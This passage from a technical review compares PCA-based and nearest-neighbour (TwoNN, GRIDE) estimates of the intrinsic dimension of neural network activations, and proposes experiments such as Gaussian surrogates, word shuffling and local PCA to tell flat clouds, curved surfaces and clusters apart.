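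A network can still use features that nearest-neighbour distances do not reveal. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that a linear map followed by ReLU can identify which features are active, with high probability, when the number of active features is at most of the order of d/log n, where d is the number of neurons and n the total number of features. The proof assumes that the active features have equal strength and nearly perpendicular directions. For 4,096 neurons and 10,000 features, d/log n is about 445, far above 20.

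Sparse features could still produce a low estimate if the same combinations recurred often. If only 1,000 combinations occurred, the 10,000 inputs would contain about ten of each, as in the example of 1,000 clusters. Strong features shared by all prompts with the same final word could have a similar effect by bringing those prompts close together, even if their other features differed.

The number of features a real layer uses is uncertain. Researchers usually look for them with sparse autoencoders, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a larger dictionary supplies candidate directions without showing that they are the model's own features. Features may also have more than one dimension. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) therefore models an activation as a sum of components from a few low-dimensional subspaces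 instead of from single directions. If each of the 20 features had two dimensions, each piece of the union would have up to 40 dimensions.

### Evenly spaced and repeated points

TwoNN assumes that points are scattered at random. A regular grid violates this assumption because its points are evenly spaced, so a point's two nearest neighbours are equally far away. The ratio of their distances is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the estimate requires dividing by zero.

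*Symmetry without a manifold* (Kam, Bessafi and Cadet, 2026) proves a more general result for group orbits, the sets of positions one point reaches under a group of symmetries. If the group is finite and its operations preserve distances, all points in an orbit have the same distance ratio, so TwoNN has no variation from which to estimate a dimension.

One example is a network that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a prime p. In the known exact solution, each number corresponds to an angle on one or more circles. With p = 47 and a single circle, the numbers become 47 equally spaced points on that circle. With all 23 possible circles, each with a different frequency, every point is equally far from every other.

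Kam and colleagues broke the symmetry by adding random noise to the positions. The first two rows below are derived from their measurements of the estimate multiplied by the noise. The last row is a control with 1,500 random points on a torus.

| Points | Noise 0.001 | Noise 0.003 | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 on one circle | 65 | 22 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| 47 on all 23 circles | 3,027 | 1,007 | 302 | 101 |
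| Random points on a torus | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2.20 | 2.87 |

For the evenly spaced points, the estimate is inversely proportional to the noise. The distances to the two neighbours differ only because of the noise, so halving the noise halves the logarithm of the ratio of the distances and doubles the estimate. For the torus, the estimate stays near the correct value of 2 until the noise becomes large. In a trained network with 64 hidden units, TwoNN estimated a dimension of 68, which is more than the ambient dimension.

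A larger neighbourhood solves the problem for the single circle. The 16th neighbour is 1.93 times as far away as the eighth, close to the factor of 2 expected on a curve. A larger neighbourhood does not help for the full set of 23 circles, because all neighbours are equally far away at every scale.

This failure makes nearest-neighbour estimates too high, so it narrows their gap with PCA estimates. It is a practical problem, unlike the fact that any finite set of prompts has dimension exactly 0. Kam and colleagues warn that it applies to experiments with equally spaced stimuli. Gurnee and colleagues computed the average activation for each character count from 1 to 150. If these averages are nearly evenly spaced along their curve, TwoNN could give a value far above the curve's dimension of 1.

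Exact repeats also make the ratio undefined, because the distance to the nearest neighbour is zero. Brown and colleagues therefore avoided duplicates when they drew smaller samples of images. In language models that don't add position vectors at the input, all prompts ending in the same token have the same last-token vector at the input layer, so TwoNN can be applied to that layer only after removing duplicates.

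## Experiments that tell the explanations apart

Several causes can produce the same PCA count and the same TwoNN estimate, so telling them apart takes an experiment for which they predict different results. Slowly decaying spectra, outlier dimensions and estimator bias share a column in the table below because all three can occur in a flat Gaussian cloud.

| Test | Flat cloud (slow decay, outliers, bias) | Curved surface | Separate clusters |
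|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian surrogate | TwoNN matches the real data | Surrogate gives a higher TwoNN | Surrogate gives a higher TwoNN |
| Random instead of trained weights | TwoNN changes only if the spectrum does | TwoNN can change on its own | TwoNN can change on its own |
| Shuffled words | TwoNN changes only if the spectrum does | TwoNN can change on its own | TwoNN depends on the number of prompts per final word |
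| Entropy of the spectrum across layers | TwoNN roughly follows it | TwoNN need not follow it | TwoNN need not follow it |
| PCA in shrinking neighbourhoods | Dimension stays high | Dimension falls gradually | Dimension falls abruptly once neighbourhoods fit inside clusters |
| More inputs | TwoNN keeps rising slowly | TwoNN settles | TwoNN settles once clusters have enough points |
| Narrow nonlinear bottleneck | Little better than PCA | Far better than PCA | Far better than PCA |

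### Replacing the activations with a Gaussian cloud

A Gaussian surrogate is an artificial cloud with the same number of points, mean and covariance as the real activations, and no other structure. To make one, draw vectors z of independent standard normal numbers and compute

$$x = \bar a + C^{1/2} z ,$$

where $\bar a$ is the mean activation and C the covariance matrix. Apart from sampling error, the surrogate has the same spectrum as the real data, and so the same PCA count and participation ratio. If its TwoNN estimate differs, the cause must be something that the covariance does not record.

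Ansuini and colleagues ran this test on the last hidden layer of VGG-16. The estimate for the real activations stayed near 18 as they changed the number of images. The estimate for the surrogate was much higher and grew with the number of points.

It is unclear how much higher the surrogate's estimate is. The paper's text reports a difference of two orders of magnitude, which would put the estimate near 1,800, but the logarithmic axis of the accompanying figure has labels only at 10 and 100. An estimate of 1,800 is also implausible for a Gaussian cloud of this size. Even a round cloud in all 4,096 dimensions would give only about 380 from 10,000 points, according to the approximation for flat clouds.

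The 90% PCA count of about 200 narrows the range further. The table applies the same approximation to two spectra with roughly that count.

| Spectrum | TwoNN, 1,000 points | TwoNN, 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with exponent 1.32 | 43 | 55 |
| 90% of the variance spread evenly over 200 directions, the rest over 3,896 | 76 | 87 |

Both rows fit an axis that runs to about 100 and show the growth with sample size that Ansuini and colleagues observed. The surrogate's estimate was therefore probably three to five times the real one, not a hundred times.

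The surrogate makes it possible to split the gap into two factors:

$$\frac{\text{PCA count}}{\text{TwoNN, real}} \;=\; \frac{\text{PCA count}}{\text{TwoNN, surrogate}} \times \frac{\text{TwoNN, surrogate}}{\text{TwoNN, real}} .$$

The first factor is the gap that a flat Gaussian cloud with this spectrum would still have because of the variance threshold and the estimator's bias. The second factor comes from non-Gaussian structure. For VGG-16, the elevenfold gap splits into about 3.6 × 3.1 assuming the power law and 2.3 × 4.8 assuming the even spread. These values are calculated, but both factors matter under either assumption.

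Ansuini and colleagues took the result as evidence of strong nonlinear relationships in the data and concluded that the activations lie on a curved surface. The test supports the first claim better than the second. Separate clusters would also disappear in the surrogate, because it fills the gaps between them. Unequal distances from the origin can have a similar effect without any curvature, and were the main reason TwoNN gave about 80 instead of 380 in the earlier example of sparse features.

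A modified surrogate could separate the effect of clusters from that of curvature. It would replace the single Gaussian cloud with one for each image category or final word, using that group's own mean and covariance. If its TwoNN estimate matched the real one, flat clusters would be enough to explain the low value. The groups would have to be much larger than the roughly two images per category in Ansuini and colleagues' sample.

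### Networks with random weights

If training bends the activation cloud or breaks it into clusters, the gap these causes produce should be smaller in a network with random weights. Ansuini and colleagues compared VGG-16 with random weights and after training. The PCA profile was much the same in both cases, but the TwoNN profile was nearly flat in the random network, while in the trained network it rose to a peak and then fell. Training raised the TwoNN estimate considerably in the middle layers and lowered it in the last hidden layer.

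The low estimates in the random network show that a gap can exist before any training. Ansuini and colleagues attribute them to the images, which already have a low TwoNN estimate. They describe a random layer as effectively an orthogonal transformation, which preserves distances and therefore the low estimate. Training narrows the gap in the middle layers and widens it in the last hidden layer, mostly by changing the TwoNN estimate.

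The 90% count is a poor guide to whether training changes the cloud's variances as well as its shape, because two spectra can have the same count but quite different leading eigenvalues, which affect TwoNN more. The number of images may also have limited the count in both networks. This comparison used images from single categories, and if each cloud had 500 images, as in the paper's other measurements of this kind, no count could exceed 450. Surrogates of the trained and the random network would show how much of the change in TwoNN comes from the spectrum.

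In another experiment, Ansuini and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST digits with randomly shuffled labels, which left it nothing general to learn. It memorised the training images perfectly, but its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. The TwoNN estimate rose in the second half of the network and nearly reached the ambient dimension at the output, whereas with correct labels it fell towards the output. The images and the architecture were the same, so the low estimate near the output depends on what the network learns. That would fit either a network that gathers each digit into a compact cluster or one that places all the digits on a single low-dimensional surface.

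In language models, training seems to affect both kinds of estimate. Lee and colleagues measured Pythia models at intermediate stages of training and found that the TwoNN estimates fell sharply before about step 1,000, then began to differ between layers. Scores on language tasks began to rise at about the same step. The PCA count also went through a transition then, so the stable PCA profile of VGG-16 does not hold for all networks.

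### Shuffling the words

Lee and colleagues also shuffled the words of each sentence in their artificial grammar, which preserves the words and sentence length but destroys the meaning. In the trained models, the TwoNN estimate fell to a low range while the 99% PCA count rose. The same thing happened in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models of different sizes, and with sentences of different lengths.

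They then tested whether either estimate correlates with the surface complexity of the text, which they measured by compressing each data set with gzip. Text with fewer regularities compresses less well, so shuffling makes the compressed file larger. They used eight kinds of text, an ordered and a shuffled form of each of the four versions of the grammar. The table gives the rank correlation between compressed size and each estimate, averaged over layers.

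| Model | 99% PCA count | TwoNN |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.47 | −0.06 |
| Pythia-160M | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.96 | −0.05 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.00 | −0.36 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The correlations for the PCA count are significant at the 5% level in every model except Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, but none of the correlations for TwoNN is significant. Lee and colleagues conclude that the PCA count reflects the form of the text and the TwoNN estimate reflects its meaning.

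The near-zero correlations for TwoNN are weaker evidence against a link with surface complexity than they seem. Within both the ordered and the shuffled texts, the estimate rises with the number of free choices, and so with compressed size, though the differences are smaller among the shuffled texts. But shuffling a text raises its compressed size and lowers the estimate. Suppose TwoNN ranked the four texts in each group exactly by compressed size, and gave every shuffled text a lower value than every ordered one. The correlation over all eight texts would then lie between −0.52 and 0.29, depending on how the compressed sizes of the two groups overlap. All nine observed correlations lie in this range, so they are compatible with an estimate that tracks surface complexity closely within each group.

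The final words may also confound the comparison between ordered and shuffled sentences, because Lee and colleagues used the activations of the last token. The ordered sentences always end in one of 50 job names, so each name ends about 200 of the 10,000 sentences. After shuffling, any of the 17 words in a sentence can come last, so there are several hundred distinct final words. A typical noun, verb or adjective ends only about 12 of the shuffled sentences, and "the" ends nearly a fifth of them.

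This change could move both estimates in the directions that Lee and colleagues observed. The centres of 50 final-word clusters span at most 49 directions, while the centres of several hundred clusters can span several hundred, which would raise the PCA count. TwoNN would still measure variation within single-word clusters, but each cluster would contain fewer points. Osman and colleagues found lower estimates with fewer points per cluster, though the smallest neighbourhood scale they tested was 16, whereas TwoNN uses 2.

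The effect on TwoNN is probably too small to explain the whole drop. If each word's activations formed a round 20-dimensional cloud, the approximation for flat clouds would give an estimate of about 14 dimensions with 200 sentences per word and about 11 with 12 sentences per word. The confound would also be weaker if every sentence ended in a full stop, because the last token would then always be the same. Shuffling only the words before the final word would remove the confound.

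This objection does not apply to one of Lee and colleagues' comparisons, because cutting the grammar's free choices from 12 to 3 does not change how often each word comes last. In fully trained models, this cut lowers the estimated dimension by about 25 for ordered text but barely lowers it for shuffled text. Early in training, the number of free choices affects the estimate for shuffled text too, but this effect fades at around step 1,000, when performance on language tasks starts to improve. The number of distinct final words does not change during training, so the model must have learned to treat ordered and shuffled text differently. The experiment cannot show whether this difference concerns meaning or just familiar word order.

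### Comparing TwoNN with the entropy of the spectrum

Schulte and Rügamer reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with the contrast between form and meaning. They found that nearest-neighbour estimates rise and fall across layers together with a linear measure, the entropy of the spectrum. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance along the ith principal component, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i .$$

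If m directions have equal variance, the entropy H is log m, so $e^H$ can serve as an effective number of directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, both the entropy and the GRIDE estimates rose in the early layers and fell in later ones. Schulte and Rügamer found similar agreement in convolutional networks and vision transformers.

Layer width is constant in these language models, so it cannot explain the profile. The average cosine similarity between prompts also hardly changed across layers, staying around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia. The activation vectors did grow longer, as did the distances between neighbours. But doubling every distance leaves their ratios, and therefore the estimate, unchanged. Growth affects the estimate only if it is uneven, for instance if it is stronger in directions that previously had little variance. Entropy measures how evenly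 the variance is spread across directions.

The evidence is a visual match between curves, and the main text gives no correlation coefficient. Many quantities in a network rise and then fall, so a similar shape does not prove a common cause. Still, one would expect this match if the activation clouds were roughly flat and their spectra changed from layer to layer.

The results of Lee and colleagues and of Schulte and Rügamer can both be true, because a 99% PCA count and an entropy can change in opposite ways, with one rising while the other falls. Consider two flat Gaussian clouds of 10,000 points. One has equal variance in 100 directions. The other has 90% of its variance in 10 directions and the remaining 10% spread over 1,000 others.

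| Measure | 100 equal directions | 10 strong and 1,000 weak directions |
|---|---|---|
| 99% PCA count | 99 | 910 |
| Effective number from entropy | 100 | 22 |
| Participation ratio | 100 | 12 |
| TwoNN (approximate) | 49 | 26 |

From the first cloud to the second, the 99% count rises ninefold while TwoNN falls by almost half. The entropy falls along with TwoNN, as Schulte and Rügamer observed across layers. Shuffling the words also raised the 99% count and lowered TwoNN, so these two changes alone are not evidence of a curved surface or of clusters. Computing the entropy for ordered and shuffled text, or making a Gaussian surrogate of each, would show whether the spectrum explains why shuffling lowers TwoNN.

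Comparing nearest-neighbour estimates across layers also requires the same kind of neighbours in each layer. Osman and colleagues found the peak in the middle layers both when a prompt's neighbours shared its final word and when they did not, so clustering by final word does not create it. But in data sets at the transition between these two cases, they found a second, sharper peak in the last layers, which they attribute to neighbours with other final words entering the calculation there. The entropy of the spectrum does not depend on which points are neighbours, so there is no reason to expect a matching peak in it.

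### PCA within small neighbourhoods

PCA can also measure dimension locally, from the covariance of a point's k nearest neighbours. The experiment repeats this measurement with smaller and smaller neighbourhoods. A small enough patch of a curved surface is nearly flat, so the estimate there should equal the surface's own dimension. In a cloud made of clusters, the estimate should drop abruptly when the neighbourhoods become small enough to fit inside a single cluster.

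In a flat Gaussian cloud, the participation ratio should instead go up as the neighbourhood shrinks. Choosing near neighbours limits the spread along the strong directions, where points would otherwise be far apart, and hardly affects the weak ones. If a direction has variance λ in the whole cloud, its variance among the neighbours is approximately

$$\frac{\lambda c}{\lambda + c},$$

where c falls as the neighbourhood shrinks. The local spectrum is therefore more even than the global one. For 4,096 directions with variances proportional to 1/k and 10,000 points, the participation ratio of the whole cloud is 48. Among the 128 nearest neighbours of a typical point it would be about 90. A fall with neighbourhood size would be evidence against a flat cloud.

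This test needs a participation ratio, or at least a comparison with a surrogate, because PCA on k neighbours cannot find more than k − 1 dimensions. A PCA count that shrinks with k may only reflect this limit. The test may also have too few points to work with. In a 20-dimensional cloud of 10,000 points, even the nearest neighbours are not very close, so a curved surface may not look flat at any testable scale.

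*How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) uses local PCA to find the tangent space, the set of directions in which a layer's activations can vary around a given point. The paper does not report how the number of dimensions changes as the neighbourhood shrinks, but its method can separate straight features from curved ones.

A straight feature contributes a multiple of one fixed direction. Making the feature stronger moves the activation along that direction, so the feature's contribution lies in the tangent space. If a feature instead traces a circle around the origin, its contribution is perpendicular to the direction of movement. Projecting an activation onto its tangent space should therefore keep the straight features and remove much of the curved ones.

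Mackey and colleagues tested this on a small network with 16 dimensions that added numbers modulo 53 and also reproduced a list of 8 numbers. It represented the addition on two circles, which occupied four dimensions, and the list along straight directions. Projecting the activations onto the tangent space preserved the reproduced list and reduced addition to chance. Keeping only the part perpendicular to the tangent space did the opposite. These results used tangent directions calculated by following small changes in the input through the network. Estimating those directions with local PCA on the activations was less accurate, because some nearest neighbours belonged to other pieces of the cloud.

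They then applied the more accurate method to Qwen-2.5 7B, OLMo-2 7B and LLaMA-3.2 3B. For each layer, they used a linear readout, the J-lens, to see which words the activations pointed to. In Qwen, the tangent part alone did at least as well as the full activation on all six sets of tests. In OLMo, the perpendicular part alone improved the results on arithmetic, and in LLaMA either part alone made them worse. Curved features therefore seem to matter for arithmetic but less for most other tasks. However, a linear readout may favour straight features, and the test measures how useful each part is for reading out words, not how much variance it has.

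### Changing the number of inputs

Taking random subsets of the activations increases the distance between neighbours, so the dimension can be estimated at different distances without new data. The TwoNN estimate should keep rising as points are added if the activations form a flat cloud with a slowly decaying spectrum, but stay the same if they lie on a well-sampled surface of low dimension.

Ansuini and colleagues ran this check on a version of VGG-16 that they had adapted to 1,440 computer-generated images of 40 objects, each in 36 views. The estimates were stable for subsets of 90 images or more. The approximation for flat clouds predicts a rise from about 30 at 90 points to about 45 at 1,440 points for the power law with exponent 1.32, so the stability counts against a flat cloud of that kind.

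It also counts, more weakly, against isolated clusters. With all 1,440 images, a point's two nearest neighbours could both show the same object as the point itself. With 90 images, there are about two per object, so the second neighbour would usually show a different object. If the objects formed tight, well-separated clusters, the estimate should have changed at the smallest sample sizes.

The check is less convincing at ruling out the effect of hubs, which are points that are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Ansuini and colleagues argue that random subsets would remove hubs, so a stable estimate shows that hubs matter little. But if points become hubs because they lie unusually close to the centre of the cloud, the most central points left in each subset will become hubs instead.

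A reviewer of the paper by Ansuini and colleagues suggested that the true dimension of real objects may be infinite, because they can vary in an unlimited number of continuous ways. Any finite estimate would then depend on the noise, the sample size and the scale. A stable estimate would reflect the main ways in which the objects vary, but could still rise with much more data.

In *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026) estimated a separate dimension for each text excerpt in Pythia-6.9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Apertus-8B from that excerpt's nearest neighbours in a fixed reference set. Small neighbourhoods gave unstable estimates, while enlarging the reference set beyond a certain size made little difference, so they used 1,000 neighbours from 15,000 reference excerpts. Each estimate therefore draws on about 7% of the reference set, and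 they caution that a stable estimate is not necessarily a local one.

### Reconstruction through a narrow bottleneck

Training an autoencoder to compress each activation vector to m numbers provides a test that doesn't use neighbour distances. PCA does the same compression with linear maps, so comparing the two reconstruction errors at each m shows how much a nonlinear description reduces the error.

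The predicted difference is large. For a flat cloud with variances 1/k in 4,096 directions, the first 20 principal components contain 40% of the variance, and a smooth nonlinear network could recover little more with 20 numbers. If the activations lay on a surface with 20 coordinates, 20 numbers could in principle recover almost all the variance. Closed surfaces need slightly more numbers, since even a circle needs two to give nearby points nearby codes.

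Ong and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on images of handwritten digits, not on a network's activations. The same test on activations would need inputs that the autoencoder had not seen in training, because a sufficiently flexible autoencoder can assign each training example its own position along a single line. That would make any data set look one-dimensional.

Clustered activations could also be reconstructed well from a few numbers, because one extra number can indicate which cluster a point belongs to and the rest can locate it within that cluster. To distinguish clusters from a continuous surface, one could move gradually from the code of one input to that of another and check whether real activations occur along the way. Gupta and colleagues ran this type of test on a single feature, the days of the week, and found almost no activations between the days.
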